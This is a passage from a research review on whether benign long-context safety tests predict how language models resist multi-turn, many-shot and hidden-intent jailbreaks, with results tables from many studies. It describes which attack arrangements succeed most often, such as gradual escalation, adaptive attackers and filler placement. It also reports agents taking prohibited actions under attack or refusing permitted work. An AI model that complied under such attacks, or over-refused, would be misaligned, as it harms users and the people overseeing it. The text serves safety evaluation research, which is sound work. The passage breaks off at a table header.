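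The attacks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations. All three judges agreed on these four clear failures, so any one of them would have been enough to find them. Most of the judges' disagreements were about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which doesn't affect whether an attack succeeded. But Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds, a single judge's score would have given the wrong verdict. Each model also judged its own replies, and the sample is too small to tell whether that made it more lenient.

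The conversations didn't show the steady decline that Salmani and Lewis found. Three of the successes came in the first round and one in the second, and in the other 11 conversations the models settled into refusing. This is weaker evidence against erosion than it seems, because *ADVERSA* stopped each conversation at the first success, so only conversations with no earlier success reached round six. With 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The attacker was also poor at long conversations because it had been trained only on single prompts. In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, it began to drop its objective after about 15 turns and thank the other model for its insights. Something similar may have happened to Salmani and Lewis's simulated users when their messages became milder.

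Franco's study has a much larger sample of judgements. Five judge models scored 6,840 answers that a quicker first scorer had marked as successful attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0% of them as harmful, and GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful. The gap would be smaller over all answers, because judges easily agree on plain refusals. But for apparent successes, the choice of judge could change the attack success rate by a factor of three.

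The percentages at depth 101 in Salmani and Lewis's study could be very different with another judge, particularly for medical guidance, where general information is hard to separate from advice that only a doctor should give. The decline itself is harder to attribute to the judge, because a judge that was equally strict throughout would be too harsh or too lenient at depth 1 as well as at depth 101. Such a judge could have created the trend only if borderline replies became more common as the conversation went on, which is possible if flat refusals gave way to long, hedged answers. Salmani and Lewis could check this fairly easily by having several judges rescore a sample of the replies, with only the objective and the single reply in view.

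## Comparisons that hold length fixed and change the content

In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the context grew longer while the simulated user kept up the pressure, so either could have made the models comply. Researchers can separate the two by filling the same length with different kinds of text. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks that includes new experiments, describes two rival explanations. Under the *accumulation* hypothesis, the volume of context weakens refusals, whatever the text is about. Under the *organisation* hypothesis, an attack works because of how it arranges the harmful goal across the conversation, and the same amount of other text would weaken refusals less.

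If accumulation explains most successful attacks, a staged conversation works mainly because it is long, and a test with server logs measures the same weakness. If organisation explains them, a model could pass that test and still be easy to attack, because the logs lack that organisation.

### Essays that worked better than harmful examples

The main evidence for accumulation comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put up to 128,000 tokens of text before each of 50 harmful requests and tested six open Llama and Qwen models. Some of the text consisted of harmful examples, as in an ordinary many-shot attack. The rest was harmless: ordinary questions and answers, Paul Graham's essays, or lorem ipsum placeholder text.

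These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, which gave in to about 3% of the requests when no text came before them:

| Text before the request | About 8,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 2.0% | 4.2% | 84.8% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 44.5% | 1.0% | 33.1% |
| Dummy Latin as questions and answers | 47.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
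| Dummy Latin as prose | 56.0% | 28.0% | 95.3% |
| Essays | 91.3% | 46.7% | 14.7% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that the examples needn't be harmful. The table clearly supports the claim about harmfulness. So do the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the main set of harmful examples never succeeded more than 10% of the time, while the essays reached 44% and the dummy prose 42%. One exception is Qwen2.5-7B at 128,000 tokens, where harmful examples did best, at 86.6%, compared with 70.8% for harmless exchanges and under 20% for dummy Latin.

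The claim about length is harder to accept. At 8,000 tokens, the rates range from 2% to 91%, but the rates in each column would be about equal if only volume mattered. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 50 requests. The essays also became less effective as more were added, whereas volume alone would make the rates rise from left to right.

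The claim rests partly on a comparison of harmful examples of different sizes. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B complied about equally often after 128 long examples (88%), 512 medium ones (85%) and 2,048 short ones (80%). But at about 8,000 tokens, it complied 6% of the time after 8 long examples, 2% after 32 medium ones and 68% after 128 short ones. Either the number of examples or something about the short ones made a large difference at that length.

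*Divide and Inject* (2026) also found no steady rise with length. It varied the amount of filler in prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The average success rate was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000.

Some of the variation in the Llama results may have nothing to do with refusal. Kim and colleagues had no harmless control, so the low attack success rates at 32,000 tokens could mean that the model had begun refusing again or that it could no longer follow the request. The high rates at 128,000 tokens are also uncertain. The instructions for the judge model focused on whether the answer accepted or rejected the request, so an answer that agreed to help and then rambled could count as a success.

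### The instruction at the top of the prompt

The prompts in all of these comparisons began with a statement that the model's safety restrictions no longer applied. The essays were therefore harmless filler added to an attack, unlike the long benign contexts a developer would encounter. The experiment shows how much filler can strengthen an existing attack.

Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be helpful, and models resisted much better. Up to 64,000 tokens, none of the six models complied with more than 10% of the requests. The starting rates were low partly because the researchers kept only requests that models had refused under this instruction. At 128,000 tokens, compliance jumped to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama-3.1-70B, reached 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, and stayed below 5% on the other three.

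At that length, the wording of the instruction hardly seemed to matter for the two weakest models. The malicious version gave 87% and 88%. This would make sense if the instruction had lost influence after 128,000 tokens of other text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found something similar with a protective instruction. It helped against several known attacks on short prompts, but its benefit shrank as the researchers added padding. With enough padding, models did worse with the instruction than with the padding alone.

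However, Kim and colleagues used the ordinary instruction only with harmful examples, never with the essays, the dummy Latin or the harmless exchanges. Their results therefore can't show whether a long harmless context, such as 8,000 tokens of essays, would make Llama-3.1-70B comply with a plain harmful request.

Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which might make harmful examples unusually ineffective against Llama models. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B from before it was trained to follow instructions, and it held up well after harmless examples but was less safe after harmful ones. The finished model was safer than the earlier version after harmful examples and less safe after harmless ones. The content of the examples may therefore matter a great deal, and training may have taught the model to resist harmful ones in particular.

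The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only closed model in the study, fit the view that content matters. The model complied with 31.1% of harmful requests after 512 varied harmful examples, and with 3.0% after 512 copies of one harmless exchange. The researchers had turned off the safety filters that normally surround the model.

Part of the disagreement with Anil and colleagues comes from what each team measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues saw the probability of a harmful answer rise steadily with more examples while the success rate stayed near zero. The source of the examples may also matter. Anil and colleagues generated new examples and found that a varied mix of topics helped the attack. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, which the models might have seen in training, and found that topic had little effect.

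### Harmless text on the same subject

Shah and colleagues come closer to isolating harmless text, because their prompts contained no instruction to drop safety rules. They combined each harmful request with innocuous passages that a model had written on related subjects. They used 80 requests and compared the results with a many-shot attack:

| Model | Request alone | With related harmless text | Many-shot attack |
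|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The increases on Llama and Qwen are large enough to take seriously. The increase on Gemini is about five requests out of 80, which could be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also gave harmful help slightly less often, so counting only refusals would have made the attack look stronger as its success rate fell.

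Gemini is the most important case for the weak form of the inference. It was the hardest of the four models to attack with harmless text and the easiest to attack with many examples, so a buyer who ranked the models on one kind of context would have been badly misled about the other. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and harmless text arranged by an attacker differs from ordinary logs, but this kind of reversal would make the weak form fail.

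On Llama-3.1-8B, related text raised the success rate much more than unrelated text of the same length, which counts against pure accumulation as the explanation. But the unrelated text was web page code, so it differed from the related passages in format as well as subject, and the results for essays and dummy Latin suggest that format can matter a lot. In Lu and colleagues' LongSafety test, by contrast, relevance mattered fairly little for two Llama models.

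Position mattered too. With about 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked better when the request came before the text than when it came after. On Llama, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen was least likely to give harmful help when the request sat in the middle, but it was also least likely to refuse there, probably because it often overlooked the request. (Hadeliya and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, but in agents that padding had made less capable.)

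Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training is part of the reason. In training examples, a refusal usually comes right after the request, but here thousands of tokens separate them. If that is right, an ordinary product could have the same problem whenever it places a user's request before a long document. They recommend that software put the request last.

Harmless text also seems to do more than give the attacker extra chances. An attacker with a fixed token budget could use it all to repeat a short request, or use some of it on harmless text and make fewer attempts. In Shah and colleagues' calculations, the best strategy always included some harmless text, and the best amount tended to grow with the budget.

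They wrote the passages to match each request's subject but didn't search for the most effective ones, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the choice of harmless exchange seems to have made a large difference. They filled the context with copies of a single exchange, apparently using a different one in each of five runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, 32 copies gave an average success rate of 35.6%, with a standard deviation between runs of 18.5 points. When they used varied exchanges and changed only the order, the standard deviation was usually below two points.

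### Asking again, or leading up to it

Li and colleagues argue that the way a conversation is organised matters. In one experiment, they tried three ways of getting four models to fulfil 100 harmful requests: asking once, asking again with slight rewording after each refusal, and escalating from safe related topics. Repetition and escalation were each limited to ten turns, and one harmful answer within the limit counted as a success.

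A single request succeeded 5% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. Repeating the request helped very little, with success rates of 9% to 45%, but escalation succeeded 44% to 96% of the time. On GPT-4o, the rates were 12% for a single request, 18% for repeated requests and 71% for escalation. Escalation's advantage can't come from having more turns, since the repeated requests had the same turn limit.

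The other experiment varied the order of the questions that came before the harmful one. Li and colleagues drew these from a set with labels for how harmful each question is. They asked them in order of increasing harm, asked only mild ones, or mixed the levels at random, always with the same number of turns. Each rate comes from 50 final requests:

| Model | Increasing harm | Mild questions only | Random order |
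|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Increasing harm worked best or tied for best on every model, but it beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. On ChatGLM, it beat the mild questions by four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well, so escalation wasn't necessary there. All seven models are small and old, and the Vicuna models have little safety training to overcome.

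Both experiments might instead be explained by whether the model's earlier replies were helpful or were refusals. Mild questions would mostly get helpful answers, and so would an escalating series that starts gently. Random order sometimes puts a harsh question early, when a refusal is likely, and repeating a refused request fills the conversation with refusals. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts that such refusals make later ones more likely. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but could by keeping the questions the same and changing only the replies.

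They did test the pace of escalation while keeping the number of steps and the final level of harm constant. Across seven schedules, the attack success rate after the last step ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. On Vicuna-7b, it was at least 86% under every schedule. This is good evidence that arrangement can matter even when length and end point are fixed. But the individual rates look unstable. Attacks on ChatGLM succeeded for 96% of requests under an evenly rising schedule here, but for 74% under what seems to be the same schedule in the experiment on question order.

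Attackers can also arrange content better by adjusting it as they go. Li and colleagues compared an attacker that followed a fixed plan with one that reread the conversation and changed its approach. Both had a limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. Success was 54% with the fixed plan and 82% with the adaptive attacker on GPT-4o, and 27% and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The adaptive attacker also had several plans to choose from, so rereading the conversation may not explain the whole increase. Either way, a test using a conversation written in advance would have made both models look safer than they were against an adaptive attacker.

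### Why the two sets of results clash

Kim and colleagues found that harmless text could weaken refusals as much as harmful examples, while Li and colleagues found that escalation weakened them far more than repetition did. Both findings can be right because the comparison texts were so different. Repeating a request for ransomware ten times isn't harmless filler, since each repetition reminds the model what the user wants and each refusal gives it an example of how to respond. Ten exchanges about gardening might weaken refusals far more than ten repetitions did, and we couldn't tell from Li and colleagues' experiment. Their mild questions are a better control, but still come from a set of questions about harmful subjects.

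Conversations with the same number of turns can also differ in length. Li and colleagues give no token counts, and refusals are usually shorter than answers. If a refusal takes 50 tokens and an answer 500, ten refusals add 500 tokens to the context and ten answers add 5,000. Escalation would then have produced a much longer context than repetition, and the extra length could explain some of its advantage. The conversations with mild questions were probably closer in length to the escalating ones, and escalation's advantage over them was smaller on most models.

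The two studies also tested very different context lengths. Ten turns usually amount to a few thousand tokens, whereas the failures under an ordinary instruction in Kim and colleagues' study appeared mostly at 128,000. Organisation might explain most of what happens in a short conversation, and accumulation might become important near the limit of the context window. Both hypotheses could be true, and an attacker with a large window could use both organisation and accumulation.

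Kim and colleagues used single prompts, while Li and colleagues held conversations in which the model wrote the earlier replies. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two formats on the same harmful goals and found that conversations exposed more weaknesses. But its single prompts came from a different attack method, so the content changed along with the format. *M2S* (2025) kept more of the content by converting conversations into single prompts, and it reports that the converted prompts can largely close the gap between the formats. The conversational format may therefore matter less than what the attacker says.

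### Unequal budgets and lenient judges

Studies that compare ways of organising an attack have another problem, which is that some attackers get more chances than others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. They started with each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. They also checked how the results changed when three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

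| Attack | Original settings, its own judge | Equal limits, its own judge | Equal limits, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, which escalates gradually, moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer switch freely between approaches, which means that much of its original score came from how much it searched. A 59% success rate from one long prompt therefore can't be compared with a 65% rate from a search of up to 50 exchanges.

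The fall in the Foot-in-the-Door rate is especially relevant because Li and colleagues used this method for their comparison with repeated requests. Their judge differed from those in *MT-JailBench*, so the 17.6% doesn't replace their 71% for GPT-4o. Requiring three judges to agree also misses any real success that one of them rejects. Still, many of the method's answers are evidently borderline, and a stricter judge could shrink the advantage of escalation. The success rate of repeated requests would probably fall less, since most of the replies were already plain refusals.

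Zhang and colleagues still found evidence that content matters after controlling for budgets and judges. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Replacing the component that writes the messages lowered success substantially, while changing how the attack handled failed turns had a more moderate effect. So some messages work much better than others at the same number of exchanges. However, none of the five attacks used irrelevant conversation, so the study compares ways of organising an attack with each other, not with the accumulation of unrelated text.

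### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a neutral conversation with an escalating one of the same token length, followed by the same harmful request, under an ordinary instruction. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* provides part of this comparison. It places 100 harmful requests in text from old books and varies the length while keeping the final question the same, but it doesn't include an equally long conversation written to wear down refusals.

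Some evidence comes from neutral or apparently harmless conversation, but none of it fills the gap. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one harmless exchange on a related subject before each harmful request. The share of requests that set off a refusal signal inside the model fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. But a single exchange is very short, and the signal isn't the same as an actual refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) analysed longer conversations, using a regression to control for length. Each additional benign move by the user was associated with a modest loss of safety, which suggests that content has an effect apart from length. But the regression can separate the two only if it describes the effect of length correctly, so conversations matched for length would be more convincing.

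Salmani and Lewis's study lacked the same neutral conversation, but adding one wouldn't make the test fair. The model would have to answer every question before the harmful request in both conversations, so that neither history contained refusals. The researchers would also need to trim the replies until the token counts matched, score only the answer to the final request, and include a harmless control.

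Much of the software for this already exists. Zhang and colleagues built *MT-JailBench* so that others can add new ways of writing messages without changing the limits or the judges. Someone could add a method that writes nine turns about gardening and then makes the harmful request on the tenth.

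## Models tested under both conditions

A developer who relies on the inference wants to predict how a particular model will behave under attack, so the best evidence comes from testing the same models under both conditions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this on a useful scale. It gave 15 models the same harmful requests surrounded by the same kind of harmless filler, with each request either stated outright or split into parts from which the model had to work out what the attacker wanted.

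The stated form is close to a test of harmless long context, because the filler comes from old books that nobody chose for their effect on refusals. The inferred form is an attack, but it hides the request, whereas escalation and many-shot prompts are meant to wear down refusals.

### The same request, stated or hidden

Fu and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. In the stated form, they inserted the request word for word at a random point in the filler. In the inferred form, they scattered two to four fragments through it, none of which contained the whole request. Of the three kinds of split, the easiest required the model only to put two pieces together, and the hardest required it to deduce a missing link. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question about the inserted material. The filler brought the prompts to about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens,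 and a third version had no filler.

A judge model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the harmful request), and only a 5 counted as unsafe. The paper describes the share of answers scored below 5 as a measure of refusal, but that share also includes partial help and confused answers, so "safety score" is a better name. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since three judges gave the same score about 96% of the time.

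Two differences between the forms probably make hiding the intent look more damaging than it is. A model that overlooks a stated request and summarises the book is scored as fully safe. The fragments also contain factual material that the stated request lacks, so a model can sometimes fulfil an inferred request largely by repeating what it has read.

### The cost of hiding and the cost of length

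These are the average safety scores across all 15 models:

| | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated requests | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Inferred requests | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 44.4 | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Without filler, the three kinds of inferred request scored 60%, 54% and 52%. At 64,000 tokens, all three were between 40% and 45%.

Hiding the intent alone lowers the score by about 44 points, and adding 64,000 tokens of filler alone lowers it by about 5. If the two drops simply added up, inferred requests at 64,000 tokens would score about 50%. They scored 41.9%, roughly 8 points lower. Fu and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals don't establish that the gap grows with length.

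Whether length increases unsafe answers more for inferred requests than for stated ones also depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Of the 1,500 answers to stated requests at each length, the number that were unsafe rose from one or two without filler to about 80 at 64,000 tokens. That is an increase of only about 5 percentage points, but it is a far larger ratio than for inferred requests, where unsafe answers rose 14 points, from 44% to 58%. Percentage points are the more relevant measure for estimating total harm.

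The average inferred score fell by about 12 points over the first 16,000 tokens and by about one more over the next 48,000, but models differed widely. On the hardest split, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% to 48% and then to 37%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 67% and then rose to 78%. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking rose from 29% to 64%.

Rises in safety scores like Qwen's are hard to interpret, because a model also looks safer when it can no longer piece the request together. Fu and colleagues checked for this by splitting up harmless tasks in the same way, but only on three models. Two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash, put the harmless tasks together correctly at least 95% of the time at every length. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 2% for safety on two of the three kinds of inferred request at 64,000 tokens. Lost ability doesn't explain the results for these two models, and it would have raised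 their safety scores.

### Is it dilution?

Two further experiments on gpt-oss-120b suggest that its safety depends on more than the amount of text. The model's safety score was 79.0% when the fragments sat next to each other in 16,000 tokens of filler, but 58.3% when they were spread out in the same amount of filler. The smaller gpt-oss-20b showed little difference (70.0% and 66.7%). Whether the fragments appeared near the start, middle or end of the text hardly mattered for gpt-oss-120b.

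The other experiment, which the first version of the paper describes in detail, replaced the old books with neutral background text on the same subject as the request. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b averaged 72% on inferred requests with the related text and 40% with the books. Fu and colleagues suggest that related text makes the request's hidden purpose easier to recognise.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite in LongSafety, where models were least safe with a relevant document. The two results may be compatible. LongSafety's instructions were stated openly, so a document on the same subject could reveal little more about their purpose and may have made them look more legitimate. If so, whether a benign-length test should use related or unrelated text depends on which failure the developer worries about.

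### High scores that didn't carry over

These results count against the strong form of the inference. At 64,000 tokens, nine of the 15 models scored at least 98% on stated requests but only 37% to 78% on the hardest kind of inferred request.

Six of the nine models had perfect scores on stated requests. With no failures in 100 requests, a developer could put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for stated requests of this kind. Averaged over the three kinds of split, the same six models failed on 22% to 48% of inferred requests, which had the same filler, length and final question as the stated requests. These two conditions are probably much more alike than a developer's own benign test and a real attack would be.

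The differences in factual content might explain part of the drop, but the strong form would hold only if they explained nearly all of it. The result also does not depend on AdvBench. On 100 requests from HarmBench, another public set, gpt-oss-20b scored 92% on stated requests at 64,000 tokens and between 51% and 65% on inferred ones.

### A ranking that did

The weak form looks much better supported. At 64,000 tokens, the rank correlation between models' scores on stated requests and their average scores on inferred requests is about 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Fu and colleagues don't report this correlation, so it is calculated here from their scores.

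For comparison, scores on inferred requests without filler have a correlation of only 0.68 with scores on inferred requests at 64,000 tokens. A buyer trying to rank models under the long version of this attack would therefore have done better with the long test of stated requests than with a short version of the attack, which is a surprising point in favour of benign-length tests. With 15 models, though, both correlations are uncertain. Their rough 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.82 to 0.98 for the long test of stated requests and from 0.26 to 0.88 for the short version of the attack.

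The 0.94 correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the 15 models gave between 98 and 100 safe answers out of 100, and differences that small could easily be chance. Counting those nine as tied lowers the correlation to 0.86, close to the maximum of about 0.89 that such a tie allows. The ranking is therefore nearly as good as it could be at separating the top nine from the other six and ordering those six, but it can't help a buyer choose among the nine, whose results under attack vary widely.

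This supports a one-sided rule. A model that fails even a few openly stated requests in a long context will probably do badly when the request is hidden, but a model that fails none might do fairly well or fail half the time. Ford and colleagues' work on image classifiers has a similar asymmetry between frequent and rare errors.

### Comparing losses instead of scores

The correlation may be high only because some models have better safety training, not because of any effect of context length. Scores on short, stated requests can't be used to test this explanation here, because almost every model scored 100%.

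Another way to look for an effect of length is to compare how much each model lost as the filler grew. The paper gives enough detail to do this for five models (520 requests each for the first three, 100 for the others):

| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 51.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 46.3% |
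| MiniMax-M2 | 100% | 96.3% | 64.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 97% | 33.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 23.7% | 16.0% |

Models that lost more on stated requests did not consistently lose more on inferred ones. GPT-4.1 lost the most on stated requests but less than 8 points on inferred ones, while gpt-oss-20b lost the least on stated requests but 35 points on inferred ones. This is weak evidence against a shared effect of length, because GPT-4.1's score on inferred requests was already too low to fall much further. But it does mean that the correlation of 0.94 gives no reason to think that models which lose less as harmless contexts grow longer also lose less as attacks grow longer.

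The table also shows that the short version of the attack was a poor guide to safety at longer lengths. Without filler, gpt-oss-120b was the safest of these five models, well ahead of all but the smaller gpt-oss model. By 64,000 tokens, its score had halved and the smaller model was safer.

### How much the ranking depends on the set-up

Which of the two gpt-oss models does better depends on the set of requests. On AdvBench at 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b on inferred requests, scoring 51% against 46%. On HarmBench it did worse, scoring 59% against 69%, although the two models scored almost the same on stated requests. A buyer choosing between them would need to know which set of requests was closer to the real threat, and probably wouldn't have that information.

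Chance also affects the scores. With no filler, the experiment on related text should have used the same prompts as the main experiment, yet gpt-oss-120b's scores on the three kinds of inferred request differed by up to six points between the two runs.

The models aren't independent either. Six of the 15 are from OpenAI, three from Google, two from Anthropic, and the other four from four different developers. Models from one developer tend to share training data and safety methods, so six OpenAI models provide less information than six models from separate companies. If only the seven developers counted as independent data points, the interval around 0.94 would widen to about 0.64 to 0.99, which would still be a clear positive relationship.

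Finally, the two tests use the same filler, final question, requests and judge. Anything specific to this setup, such as a model's tendency to ignore stray sentences in old books, would affect both scores and raise the correlation. A test that puts an ordinary request after server logs has much less in common with a test that uses a staged conversation, and nobody has calculated the correlation between those two across this many models.

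### The effect of reasoning effort

Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on gpt-oss-120b and averaged its safety score over the three kinds of inferred request:

| Reasoning effort | No filler | 64,000 tokens | Reasoning tokens used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 50 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 220 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 599 |

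With more effort, the model more often noticed in its reasoning that the assembled request was harmful, and then refused. The benefit was largest in long contexts, where moving from low to high effort gained 51 points instead of 20. At low effort, the model may have used most of its reasoning to assemble the request and had little left to judge it.

Medium and high effort are one point apart without filler and 23 points apart at 64,000 tokens. A developer who chose medium effort because it was cheaper, based on a test without filler, would have given up a lot of safety without knowing it.

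The effort setting also complicates any ranking of models. In the main comparison, which used default settings, gpt-oss-120b averaged 40% on inferred requests at 64,000 tokens. At low effort it would have dropped below GPT-4.1, and at high effort it would have been among the six models with perfect scores on stated requests. A result from harmless long contexts at one setting may be of little use for judging a deployed product that uses another.

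### Hidden intent and open pressure

The type of attack is the main limitation for the question of wearing down refusals. A model given scattered fragments may comply because it doesn't recognise their combined purpose. In a staged conversation, the harmful goal is often obvious after a few turns, and the model has to keep refusing a persistent user. The ability to recognise a hidden purpose could be quite separate from the ability to keep refusing under pressure.

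There is good evidence that the models in this study failed mainly because they didn't recognise the harm. When Fu and colleagues added an instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information, average safety on inferred requests rose from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2, from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1. The models evidently could judge the requests when prompted to. However, the instruction also raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3% to 13.3%. The same reminder would probably help less against an open campaign of persuasion, where the model has already recognised the harm and refused.

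One model, gpt-oss-20b, appears in studies of both conditions. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, which had no long filler and nothing hidden, its first replies about weapons were all safe, but only 55% were safe within ten more messages. In another study, it scored 99% on explicitly stated requests in 64,000 tokens of old books. The studies differ in almost everything else, so the comparison is loose, but it does not support the strong form of the claim.

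For the weak form, the nearest evidence on another kind of attack is Gemini 2.0 Flash's reversed ranking in Shah and colleagues' study. That study tested only four models, so it is weaker evidence than the result from 15, but it is a reason not to extend the 0.94 from hidden requests to attacks in general. The 15 models are also getting old, as the newest, such as GPT-5.2, came out about a year ago.

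### The same agents, attacked and left alone

*BLINDSPOT* resembles the missing comparison for agents. It tested 13 models in more than 2,500 runs of office work, such as finding and sharing files, averaging 14.7 turns each. In some runs, a simulated attacker tried to get the agent to break a rule, often by claiming urgency or approval that didn't exist. In others, an ordinary employee asked for something the rules allowed.

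*BLINDSPOT* measures different things in the two kinds of run, though. Under attack, it counts how often the agent does something prohibited. In the ordinary runs nothing prohibited comes up, so the agent can't fail by doing harm, and the paper counts how often it finishes the job and how often it refuses without good reason. Testing the inference would require a run in which an employee does 14 turns of routine work and then, without any build-up, asks for something the rules forbid.

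What the benchmark can show is whether agents that do ordinary work well also resist attack. These are the results for six of the 13:

| Agent | Prohibited action under attack | Permitted tasks completed | Permitted tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 69% | 30% |
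| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

Across all 13 agents, the rank correlation between completing permitted tasks and resisting attack is about 0.71 (again calculated here). Nearly all of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked second under attack but third from last on permitted tasks. Without it, the correlation is 0.97. The agents that gave in to attacks most often also tended to refuse the most permitted tasks. Both patterns could reflect a general ability to read the rules and apply them correctly.

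Unlike in Fu and colleagues' study, these agents ranked in nearly the same order under short attacks as under long ones, but short attacks succeeded much less often. GPT-4o took a prohibited action in 5% of attacked runs when the attacker had one turn and in 22% over the full run. Letting the attacker read the agent's replies and adapt to them raised the rate from 11% to 22%. GPT-4o also went on to take a prohibited action in 27% of the runs in which it first refused.

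Some of the published figures contradict each other. Llama-3.3-70B is reported to have completed 97% of permitted tasks and refused 10%, which adds up to 107% even though each run has only one outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol took prohibited actions in 2% of attacked runs, but is reported to have switched from refusing to taking a prohibited action in 4% of them. The paper calls its results preliminary. Errors of this size hardly affect the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3, but they are as large as the differences among the best agents.

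## Evidence from inside models and from attempted fixes

Scores can show whether the same models resist both kinds of long context, but not why. Knowing why would help predict how models respond to untested attacks. If server logs and staged conversations both weaken refusal by making the model lose track of the harmful request, a model that keeps track of it should resist both. But if a staged conversation makes the request look harmless, a model could keep perfect track of it and still comply.

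Researchers have looked for the cause by measuring the internal activity of open models and by applying fixes to see which failures go away.

### A score for refusal

At each layer of its network, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). To find the *refusal direction*, researchers give the model many harmful and many harmless requests, average the lists at the last token of each group, and subtract one average from the other:

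$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

A new request whose last token has the list $h$ then gets the score

$$s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The direction is (3, 4), and the two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A ransomware request that gives (2, 5) on its own scores 5.2. If it gives (1, 2) after a long context, its score falls to 2.2, about halfway between the scores of the two averages.

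There is good evidence that this direction can control refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues found it in 13 open chat models. Adding it to a model's activity made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

Recognising harm isn't quite the same as refusing, though. *HARC* (2026) found that the two have clearly different directions in some layers. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a model's internal activity marked 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous, but the model still gave harmful answers to all 62.

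### Tool descriptions mattered more than length

*Tool Specifications Matter*, a July 2026 study by Pan, Yang and colleagues, used the refusal direction to find which part of an agent's context weakens refusal. They had a model rewrite each of 400 harmful requests into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They extracted the direction from 280 of these pairs in ordinary chat, then scored the other 120 pairs while adding the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time.

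The table shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

| What the model reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
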